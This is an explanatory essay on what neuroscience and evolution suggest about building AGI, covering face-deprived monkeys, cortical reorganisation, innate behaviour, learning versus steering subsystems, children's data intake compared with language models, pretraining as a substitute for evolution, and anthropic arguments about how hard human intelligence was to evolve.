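Face recognition ought to be a good example of evolved specialisation. Faces mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, and both people and monkeys have patches of cortex in predictable places that respond to them. Two research groups raised monkeys without letting them see any faces, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Yoichi Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant macaques apart from other monkeys for six months to two years, with human caretakers who wore masks. When he then showed them photographs, they looked at faces in preference to other objects and could tell individual human faces apart, as well as individual monkey faces. He then let each macaque see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Afterwards they were good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen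 and poor with the other kind.

For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three monkeys without letting them see faces, then scanned their brains. The monkeys did not develop the usual face patches, but they did develop patches for other things, including hands, and their maps of the visual field were normal. When they looked at pictures of other monkeys, they looked less at the faces and more at the hands than ordinary monkeys did.

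The experiments measured different things, which removes some of the conflict. A monkey with no face patch might still tell faces apart using its general ability to recognise shapes. But the results do disagree on whether monkeys prefer faces before they have ever seen one, and both groups of animals were small. An innate preference could also depend on structures outside the cortex, in which case it would be weak evidence about how uniform the cortex is.

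Arcaro and colleagues have the more direct evidence about the patches themselves, but they acknowledge that the monkeys may have started with face patches and lost them through disuse. They propose that face patches develop because infants spend a lot of time looking straight at faces, which repeatedly stimulates the part of the cortex that handles the centre of the visual field. The map of the visual field is there at birth and is much the same in every monkey, so the patches would end up in the same places without the genome encoding what a face looks like.

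This supports Cannell's appeal to geography. It also means that the map, which is quite specific, has to be in place before the learning begins. The blind people whose face area responds to touch fit this idea less well, since they have never looked at anything. Other connections must help to make that area respond to faces.

### Is it reorganisation?

Makin and Krakauer reject the idea that areas of cortex take over one another's functions. They count a change as reorganisation only if the area receives a new input and performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and if the rest of the brain uses the result in behaviour. They conclude that no case they examined meets all three conditions.

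Their opening example comes from mice, whose cortex has a separate cluster of cells for each whisker. After a stroke destroys one cluster, its neighbours appear to take over the lost whisker, but some of their cells already responded to that whisker before the stroke. The researchers found that no new cells began responding to it. The existing responses grew stronger, and only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on the one that remained.

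Makin and Krakauer apply the same reasoning to an experiment in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the cells in the primary visual cortex responded only to the open eye, which textbooks describe as a takeover. But most of those cells respond to both eyes in a normal cat, so the open eye's input was already there and grew stronger.

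Blindness is a harder case for Makin and Krakauer, because visual cortex that processes grammar would be doing something new. They reply that activity in a scan doesn't show that an area contributes anything. Magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt a patch of cortex from outside the skull provide better evidence. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors that blind people made when reading Braille. But these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did, which is odd if the visual cortex is only helping out. The effects of a pulse also spread beyond its target. Makin and Krakauer also note that the new responses mostly occur in the later visual areas, some of which may deal with several senses in sighted people too.

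Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they don't think stronger existing inputs can explain everything. Strengthening an old connection might make visual cortex active whenever a blind person listens, but it would not obviously make that activity depend on how complicated the grammar is or how hard the sum is. They still use "reorganisation" for a change in when an area is active and which networks it works with, and do not claim that anyone has proved that the area performs a new computation. They also report evidence against reorganisation. In people blind from early life, the connections between visual areas still follow the map of a visual field that has never received an image.

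This dispute is partly about terminology, but the substantive disagreement matters for AI. Instead of reorganisation, Makin and Krakauer propose that each area has a fixed computation which it can apply to input from several senses. That makes the cortex more general than Cosmides and Tooby's collection of specialised modules, but less general than Cannell's universal learner. If Makin and Krakauer are right, an AI builder needs as many computations as the cortex has, and no amount of data will turn one into another. If Saccone and colleagues are right, a builder needs fewer, because the same tissue can learn vision in one person and grammar in another. The grammar findings favour Saccone and colleagues, but if disrupting a precisely defined patch of a blind person's visual cortex impaired only grammar, that would be far more convincing than another scan.

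### A shared circuit with preset inputs

Reading is a useful example for a position between one learning system and many specialised parts. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution can't have built a brain area for reading, yet literate adults have one in much the same place on the left side of the brain. Finding a function in the same place in different people therefore doesn't prove that natural selection put it there.

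The location isn't arbitrary either. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* describes a study in which this area responded to faces in adults who could not read, while in literate adults the responses to faces were largely on the right side. In schoolchildren, responses to words emerged in areas that had earlier responded to pictures of tools and limbs. One interpretation is that the area originally analysed small combinations of visual features, and that letters happened to suit it.

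An intermediate view is that the cortex repeats one basic circuit with regional variations, the genome determines which signals each region receives first, and experience shapes what the region then learns to do. The variations might be in the types of cell, the range of the connections or the rule by which synapses change. This view explains why the ferrets' auditory cortex learned to process images but with a cruder map, and why face patches form in predictable places but develop only with exposure to faces. It can also explain why damage in infancy is so often permanent, since only a few regions may have both the right variation and the right connections to take over.

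Cannell is closer to this view than his headline claim suggests. In the discussion under his post, he said that the brain is "certainly not a pure ULM" (universal learning machine) and that different modules probably use different learning rules. Zador, who starts from the opposite position, also comes close to this view with his idea of an innate scaffold for face recognition. They still differ on how many variations there are and how much each one matters.

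This is a better prospect for someone building AGI than many separate mechanisms would be, because a variation on a working circuit is easier to find than a new circuit. It still leaves design work, because nobody has a list of the variations or knows which of them human language and reasoning depend on. An engineer who copied one patch of visual cortex perfectly might find that it learned to see but not to plan.

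## What evolution gives a brain before it starts to learn

Young animals have many abilities they have not had time to learn. Spiders are born ready to hunt, a colt can walk within hours, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Mice defend themselves against a dark shape that looms overhead like a diving hawk. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, and that no undiscovered learning method could account for all of it.

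Deer mice provide a cleaner test, because researchers can separate what a pup inherits from how it is raised. Some species dig burrows with much longer and more complicated tunnels than closely related species do. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

### When it pays to learn

Zador explains the advantage of innate behaviour with two imaginary species whose adults are equally able to survive and reproduce. Species X has 98% of that ability at birth. Species Y starts with 50% and needs a month of learning to reach the adult level. X displaces Y because more of its young survive the first month and because it can breed sooner.

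Even a modest difference in survival compounds over generations. Suppose that 80 of Y's young survive the month for every 100 of X's, and that the species are otherwise equal. After 20 generations, the ratio of Y to X will be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of what it was.

Evolution favors learning if it improves adult performance enough to make up for the early losses. In this example, each surviving Y would have to leave more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many young as each surviving X, and even more if Y also breeds later. Learning is most likely to meet this condition where the world changes too quickly for natural selection to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows near its own home.

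Most animals combine innate abilities with learning. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Rat pups start forming a map out of these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, though a rat has to learn each map. Zador thinks language may work similarly, with innate circuits that help a child learn whichever language it hears.

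Humans fit his argument less well. He acknowledges that we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, and in his model a long childhood evolves only if the learning is useful enough to justify it. His examples of colts and burrows are therefore much better evidence about horses and mice than about where mathematics comes from. But a long childhood doesn't prove that we learn every ability that appears during it, since some may mature with age.

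### Two loops

Zador treats evolution as a second, slower kind of learning. An animal learns during its lifetime by changing its synapses, and this inner loop sits within an outer loop in which evolution works over many generations like reinforcement learning, with the number of offspring as the reward. Evolution builds in what AI researchers call inductive biases, assumptions that make a learner quick on some problems and slow on others. Every learner has some, because every learning method does badly on some kind of data.

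When a network starts with random connection strengths, training has to do the work of both loops, evolution and learning. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for the process as "supervised learning".

Byrnes, the AI safety researcher, accepts that there are two loops in nature but doubts that AI will need both. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he describes a program in which an outer algorithm, the learning procedure, repeatedly edits an inner algorithm that plays Pac-Man. Evolution edited the brain in a similar way. But people have generally written learning algorithms themselves, and Byrnes expects them to write the one for AGI too. In that case, programmers would take the place of evolution, and training would correspond to childhood.

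### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems, and *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by the former Google DeepMind researcher Adam Marblestone, explains how they work together. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, can do little useful at birth and learns a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hard-wired. It produces reflexes, drives and the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

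Evolution has made food, warmth, play, exploration and company rewarding. Survival and reproduction themselves would be useless as rewards, because an animal that had to wait for them would learn too late. Different species have different rewards, which would explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, even though both have much the same kind of cortex.

The steering subsystem also does its own sensory processing. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, can detect movement, threats and faces without the visual cortex. This might explain why Sugita's macaques preferred faces before they had ever seen one.

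It is harder to see how hard-wired circuits could reward or punish anything that our ancestors never encountered. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone she admires feels ashamed, but nothing in her hypothalamus represents "scientist". To explain this, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one response of the steering subsystem.

A fear of spiders, for example, can start when a small, dark thing scuttles towards a child and her brainstem makes her flinch. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem, and it strengthens the connections from those that were active just before the flinch. Some of those neurons represent spiders. Later, the word "spider" activates the same neurons, and the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch even though no spider is there. The innate circuit still contains no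 concept of a spider, but it now responds to the idea of one. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including some for laughing, crying and getting goosebumps.

Marblestone emphasised the rewards more in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI researchers have focused on how a network is built and neglected what it is trained to do. A language model starts with one simple objective, predicting the next piece of text. Marblestone suspects that evolution created many objectives, for different parts of the brain and different ages, that together act as a curriculum. This would help to explain how so much gets through the genomic bottleneck. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very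 little space.

The main physical evidence is a count of cell types. In mice, a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, while the cortex repeats a smaller set. Marblestone reasons that hard-wired circuits need distinctive cells so that growing neurons can connect to the right ones, whereas a learning system can be much the same everywhere. Fruit flies provide some support for the idea that brains use many separate teaching signals. They have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and each kind sends signals to its own part of the fly's learning centre.

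The cell counts fit the theory but don't confirm it. The hypothalamus also controls hunger, hormones and body temperature, and those jobs might require many types of cell even if the hypothalamus played no part in the cortex's learning. Marblestone told Patel that nobody yet knows how all these cells are connected or what the circuits do.

If Byrnes is broadly right, Zador's animal examples are compatible with Cannell's idea of a universal learner. A colt could walk within hours of birth using circuits in its brainstem and spinal cord, even if its cortex began almost blank.

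### What a machine could leave out

A machine doesn't need a taste for salt or a fear of insects to do accounting. Asterisk suggests that a brain-like AGI would need fairly few parts: a learning system, at least a simple steering system, and something like Thought Assessors if the concepts it learns are to affect its goals. Byrnes thinks engineers could build one without understanding human social instincts, although understanding them would help engineers make it care about people.

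But some of the drives that make our motives human also direct our learning. A baby who finds voices rewarding gets more practice with language than one who is equally interested in every noise. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computer model of how learning could build on a few innate biases. The model starts out able to detect one object making another move, and uses this to learn what hands look like. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, recognizing hands and having an innate face detector are enough for the model to learn where someone is looking. A child who can follow an adult's gaze can then learn by imitation.

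A machine needs the information these drives provide, but it may not need the drives. Developers choose the text a language model learns from, so the model doesn't need an urge to listen to people. A robot that had to find its own experience would probably need something like curiosity.

### How much data a child gets

In 2019, Zador compared children with a system that had learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many answers in a year, a child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night. He concluded that children don't learn to recognise things mainly from labels.

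Language models can learn from unlabeled text, but they need an enormous amount of it. Patel says in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, so the model gets roughly 110,000 times as many.

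LeCun argues that this leaves out most of what a child takes in. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. That gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

LeCun counted 2 bytes per token, which makes Llama 3's training text 3 × 10¹³ bytes. By this measure the child has had nearly 40 times as much data as the model. In later talks he assumed 1 byte per fibre per second, which reduces the ratio to about four.

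Much of the visual data is repetitive, since what a child sees changes little from moment to moment. LeCun considers this an advantage, because self-supervised learning works by finding predictable patterns. But children born blind get none of this data, and they still learn to talk and reason. Vision may account for much of what sighted children know about objects and movement, but it can't be essential for learning a language from so few words.

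The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well a network can learn language from about as many words as a child hears. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) quotes one of the organisers' aims, to find out what features of human learning matter. The candidates include learning through several senses, interacting with others and innate biases about the structure of language.

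*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that new architectures and training objectives did better in the 2025 round than curriculum learning, which gives a model easy material before hard material. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the winner on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track. Most chatbots learn by predicting the next word, but this model learned by filling in words hidden anywhere in a passage, and the choice of hidden words adapted as it trained. Marblestone similarly guesses that each area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part, though one contest winner is weak evidence about the brain. The 2026 round is the first to go beyond English, with a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes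 Multilingual*).

Models trained on this little text learn a lot of grammar, but with gaps. For example, they only partly learn to handle questions such as "What did Anna say that Ben bought?", where "what" is the object of a verb much later in the sentence.

The comparison with children is unfair in both directions. The models can go through their 100 million words ten times, with no limit on computing power, but those in the text-only tracks get no images or sound and no conversation. The contest also has its own outer loop, because every year the teams try many designs and build on the ones that score well. A model that matched a child would show that nobody needs to program grammar by hand, but it wouldn't show that a learner can do without a good starting design.

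In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one baby had worn on his head at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. The network learned to match what people said with what the camera was filming at the time. When the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

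Nobody had built any knowledge of balls into the network, so a general method can learn at least some first words from ordinary experience. But naming objects is only a small part of language. The network also had no innate drives of its own but benefited from the baby's, because his interests helped decide where the camera pointed.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it had to learn this from scratch by reinforcement learning, it would start by twitching its muscles at random and wouldn't get far. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) thinks AI needs a head start comparable to the one evolution gave the zebra. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text and other data. Developers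 won't rerun evolution, but they can train a model to imitate the plentiful text on the internet, then use reinforcement learning to build on what it has learned.

In the early days of OpenAI, he worked on a program meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without a head start, it began by pressing keys and clicking more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. He told Patel that developers now build such programs on top of pretrained language models, and that these programs are much more competent. Computers and training methods have also improved since then, but the change is still good evidence that pretraining can provide part of what evolution gives a brain.

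Patel objected that evolution gives us a way of acquiring knowledge more than knowledge itself, and a comparison of sizes supports him. The version of Llama 3 he discussed has 70 billion connection strengths, which take up 140 billion bytes at 2 bytes each. The whole human genome can hold only about 1/190 as much, so pretraining must give a model something far more detailed than evolution gives a brain.

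Karpathy agreed that evolution passes on a highly compressed starting point. He replied that pretraining both fills the model with facts and develops circuits for solving problems and for learning from the text it is given. Given a few examples of a new task, a language model will often continue the pattern without any change to its connection strengths. In this respect, pretraining resembles the outer loop and the conversation resembles the inner one. Karpathy would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he thinks models rely too much on what they remember.

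Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks pretraining is the wrong place to start. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that prior knowledge has to be about something, so that a learner can check it against what happens. A language model learns what a person would say next, which in his view gives it no goal in the world and no way to tell a right action from a wrong one. He thinks infants learn by trying things out, since nobody shows them how to move their eyes or wave their hands.

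Patel countered with the example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to the trial and error that we share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

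Sutton conceded to Patel that a language model could in principle serve as the starting point for learning from experience. But in his experience, AI researchers who start with human knowledge become attached to it, and methods that make better use of computing power then overtake theirs. One precedent is AlphaZero, which taught itself Go without studying human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy doubts that the precedent applies, because Go is a small, closed world compared with reality.

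Sutton sounds less hostile to prior knowledge in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab. He said prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects people to copy trained robots and let the copies keep learning, so that each robot doesn't have to start from scratch. His main complaint in the interview is that a language model's connection strengths stop changing once it is in use. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Human writing contains little about how to do this, so the drone would have to learn mostly by flying.

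So even Sutton doesn't insist on a blank start. Pretraining seems a workable substitute for evolution on tasks people have written a lot about, but a poor one for skills like the drone's or the zebra's. It also doesn't supply the reward signals that Byrnes and Marblestone consider so important, so developers add those afterwards, for example by rewarding a model when it solves a maths problem or its code passes a test.

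These rewards are crude compared with the ones in Marblestone's account, but it isn't clear how much that matters. Karpathy thinks people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual problems. If he is right, an AI may not need rewards as elaborate as a human's to think well. The blogger Zvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He says he predicts people's behaviour better, including his own, when he assumes they do use reinforcement learning for such problems.

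## How hard it was for evolution to produce human intelligence

Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence, and Zador says something similar about a mouse. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued for this view in 1988 by pointing out that the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement contain a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. In Moravec's view, we see and walk so well that we don't notice how difficult it is, and reasoning feels difficult because we are still bad at it. He concluded that abstract thought "is not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it."

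Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier to build into machines than perception and movement. Arithmetic is a clear example. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after years of work, and only the first 527 were correct. By 1989 a computer had calculated more than a billion digits, but no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a toddler.

Moravec also claimed that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of how to perceive and act supports it. If so, someone building AGI can't skip straight to reasoning, the easy part. In *Robots That Rove*, he recommended starting with mobile robots as the most likely route to common sense. But in *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared human calculation to making small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which people can do only by calming the water. He thought it much easier to make the ripples in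 a shallow pan, which in this comparison is a device like an abacus. So he thought machines could calculate without the older knowledge of perceiving and acting, but would need it for common sense. Science and planning probably require both calculation and common sense.

### What the dates show

Zador dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and thinks they may have been roughly as intelligent as sharks. The basic organisation of the neocortex was in place by about 100 million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. If those 500 million years were one calendar year, the neocortex would be in place by about 19 October, our ancestors would split from those of chimpanzees on 27 December, and our species would appear at around seven in the evening on 31 December.

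Zador infers that language and reason may be relatively easy to achieve once the rest of the brain is in place. A mouse already has most of the rest, since it can find its way around, recognise food and escape from a hawk. He therefore expected the step from a mouse to a person to be much smaller than the step from the AI of 2019 to a mouse.

But the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that evolution was not aiming at intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so natural selection often works against them, and much of it acts on unrelated traits such as resistance to parasites. The 500 million years may therefore exaggerate how hard the foundation was. The last 6 million years may instead understate the difficulty. *How hard is implementing intelligence?*, a 2018 blog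 post, notes that getting from apes to people may have required few steps, or evolution may have gone unusually fast because people were competing to outwit each other.

The problems that are hard for evolution also differ from those that are hard for engineers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as harder for evolution than for engineers. He treats how hard something is for evolution as an upper limit on how hard it is for engineers, since they can plan ahead and use theory.

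### A bigger primate brain

Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, estimates that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, somewhat fewer than Zador's round figure of a hundred billion. The count comes from dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. Primates have more neurons than other mammals with brains of the same size, and the human brain has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. Its division of neurons between the cortex and the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, according to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*.

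The cortical counts for apes and elephants below come from *The elephant brain in numbers*, and the whole-brain counts for the same animals from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

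An elephant has far more neurons than a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. People have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, though the ape figures are estimates and the human ones vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages for the human cortex were 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons.

Doubling the cortex may not require much genetic change. Neurons come from progenitor cells, which first multiply by dividing into more progenitors. One extra round of division doubles their number, and so potentially the number of neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes studies of organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. One stage of the progenitors' division cycle lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. The article suggests that small changes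 in gene regulation may have helped enlarge the human brain by prolonging growth before birth.

A few genes found only in humans and our extinct relatives also affect this process. The NOTCH2NL genes make progenitors turn into neurons later. ARHGAP11B arose about 5 million years ago, when part of an older gene was duplicated. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put it into marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are normally almost smooth, and the fetuses grew a larger cortex with folds. The researchers examined the fetuses before birth, so nobody knows whether the extra neurons would have made the monkeys cleverer.

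The supply of food may have limited brain size more than the brain's design did. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors escaped an energy limit that still applies to other apes. Engineers can build a bigger network by buying more chips and electricity.

Cell counts can't show that the wiring stayed the same. The human cortex has more distinct areas than the cortex of other primates, and a small change in long-range connections could matter a great deal without changing the number of neurons. Still, the counts make it less likely that human intelligence required an entirely new kind of brain.

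### Apes and toddlers take the same tests

If people were simply cleverer apes, young children should outperform apes on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tests included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tests included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

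| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tests and scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, which children then use to acquire everything else. They acknowledged that the human speciality might instead be reasoning about hidden causes, including other people's intentions, because the children also did better on three of the four tests of cause and effect.

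Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the apes and children differed in much more than species. The apes were in cages, were between three and 21 years old, and had spent much less of their lives around human gestures. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes who had grown up in a human environment did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues had checked whether shyness explained the apes' low social scores and found that the children were shyer, but this doesn't address the objection that the apes lacked practice.

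Results from monkeys also make it harder to explain intelligence by neuron count. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave these tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored about as well as the apes. The monkeys have 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons, compared with a chimpanzee's 8 billion. Either the tests don't measure what the extra neurons do, or having more neurons helps less than the idea of a scaled-up brain suggests.

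### What culture adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that much of the difference between people and apes comes from accumulated culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills, stranded in the Australian interior in 1861, ate large amounts of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Nardoo destroys vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly. The Yandruwandha had a safe way to prepare it, which had taken generations to develop. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked this method, and both men died.

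*Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reports that researchers now largely agree that apes have culture too, and argue instead about which kinds of social learning apes use. Researchers have trained captive apes to imitate on command. But *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that apes explicitly teach their young. If each generation copies and teaches less, discoveries are less likely to build up.

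If Henrich is right, the biological step from ape to human was smaller than our achievements suggest. People had roughly modern brains long before anyone wrote or did algebra. A machine that can learn from the written record, as language models do, would not have to rediscover everything in it. It would still need whatever allowed people to add to that record.

### Why our own existence proves so little

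Shulman and Bostrom argue that human intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though unguided evolution produced it on the one planet we know well, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to ask how hard it was.

Suppose we start out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely. On Easy, intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life. On Hard, it evolves on one in a billion, but the universe is so large that it still happens somewhere.

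Now imagine that a probe lands on a randomly chosen planet with life and finds an intelligent species. The probability of this is 1/10 if Easy is true and 1/1,000,000,000 if Hard is true, so the discovery favours Easy by 100 million to one.

We did not choose Earth that way. Anyone who asks whether intelligence evolved on their own planet will find that it did, so the probability of that observation is 1 on either hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives

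P(Easy | intelligence here) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is where we started. Evolution may have found a smooth path to human intelligence, or it may have had one extraordinary piece of luck, and our existence can't tell us which.

This calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, that our existence makes hypotheses with more observers like us more likely. Easy produces 100 million times as many civilisations as Hard, so adding this assumption returns the odds to roughly 100 million to one. Shulman and Bostrom leave the dispute open, but note that the second assumption has odd consequences. For example, anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to an infinite number of observers like us must become certain that the number is infinite.

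### Crows and octopuses

Even on the self-sampling assumption, the evolutionary record can provide some evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. We were bound to find intelligence, and anything it depends on, among our own ancestors, but we might not have found clever animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree.

The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our line split from that of birds about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

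In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted Herrmann's tests for eight ravens. By four months old, the ravens performed much like adult apes on the tests of quantities, cause and effect, and social skills. Being hand-raised by the experimenters may have helped them on the social tests. Birds have no six-layered cortex, so this level of intelligence can't require one.

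Suppose that tool-using animals had a 1/2 chance of evolving on some other branch from the wormlike ancestor if such intelligence is easy to evolve, and a one-in-a-million chance if it is hard. Finding tool users such as crows and octopuses would then be 500,000 times more likely if it is easy. These probabilities are invented, but any large difference between them would make the finding strong evidence that such intelligence is easy to evolve.

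This evidence covers only the steps that evolution took more than once. The shared ancestor already had nerve cells, and may also have had some less obvious feature that made intelligence possible later. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Crow and octopus brains might also be poor starting points for evolving human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat anyone and still be a poor starting point for AGI.

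No other branch of the evolutionary tree has reached human intelligence. That could mean the final step is hard, but the first species to take it may also prevent others from following. People have driven many animals to extinction and become the dominant tool-users themselves. *How hard is implementing intelligence?* suggests that other animals faced separate obstacles, such as birds' inability to support a large brain and dolphins' lack of limbs suited to tools.

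### How many lucky breaks there could have been

Shulman and Bostrom also use timing to limit how much luck could have been involved in the last few million years. They borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one lock would take a million years on average, the successful people will have opened it within the hour. They will have spent similar amounts of time on each of the hard locks, and will have about that much time left at the end.

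For evolution, a "hard step" is a chance breakthrough that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence required seven hard steps, the probability of completing them as early as we did, on a planet that completes them at all, would be

(4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.22.

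More steps would make our early arrival even less likely. Hard steps also tend to be spread out. If the seventh step was recent, the probability that any of the other six occurred in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6 ÷ 4,500, or less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Human intelligence may still have required a new mechanism, with language an obvious candidate, and that mechanism could be extremely hard to produce. But the neuron counts and growth genes suggest that the human brain is a bigger version of an existing one, and the tests on children suggest that better social learning accounts for much of what the bigger brain achieves. The short final step to human intelligence therefore probably required few new mechanisms, and someone who had built a chimpanzee's mind might be close to building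 a human one.

That leaves the question of how hard it is to build a chimpanzee's mind, or even a mouse's. Crows and octopuses suggest that evolving a clever animal from a worm did not require astronomical luck, but even a reliable process can take a very long time. How much computation it would take to match evolution's search is a separate question. Engineers may also be able to skip some of the work, since language models can do advanced mathematics without first acquiring a mouse's skills. If AGI means a machine that can do cognitive work, building the abilities of these animals is a major obstacle only to the extent that cognitive work depends on them.

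## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

Human intelligence looks general because people can do things that didn't exist while the human brain was evolving, such as keeping accounts, writing contracts and playing chess. LeCun thinks it only looks general to us, because we don't notice all the things we can't do.

### An argument about chess

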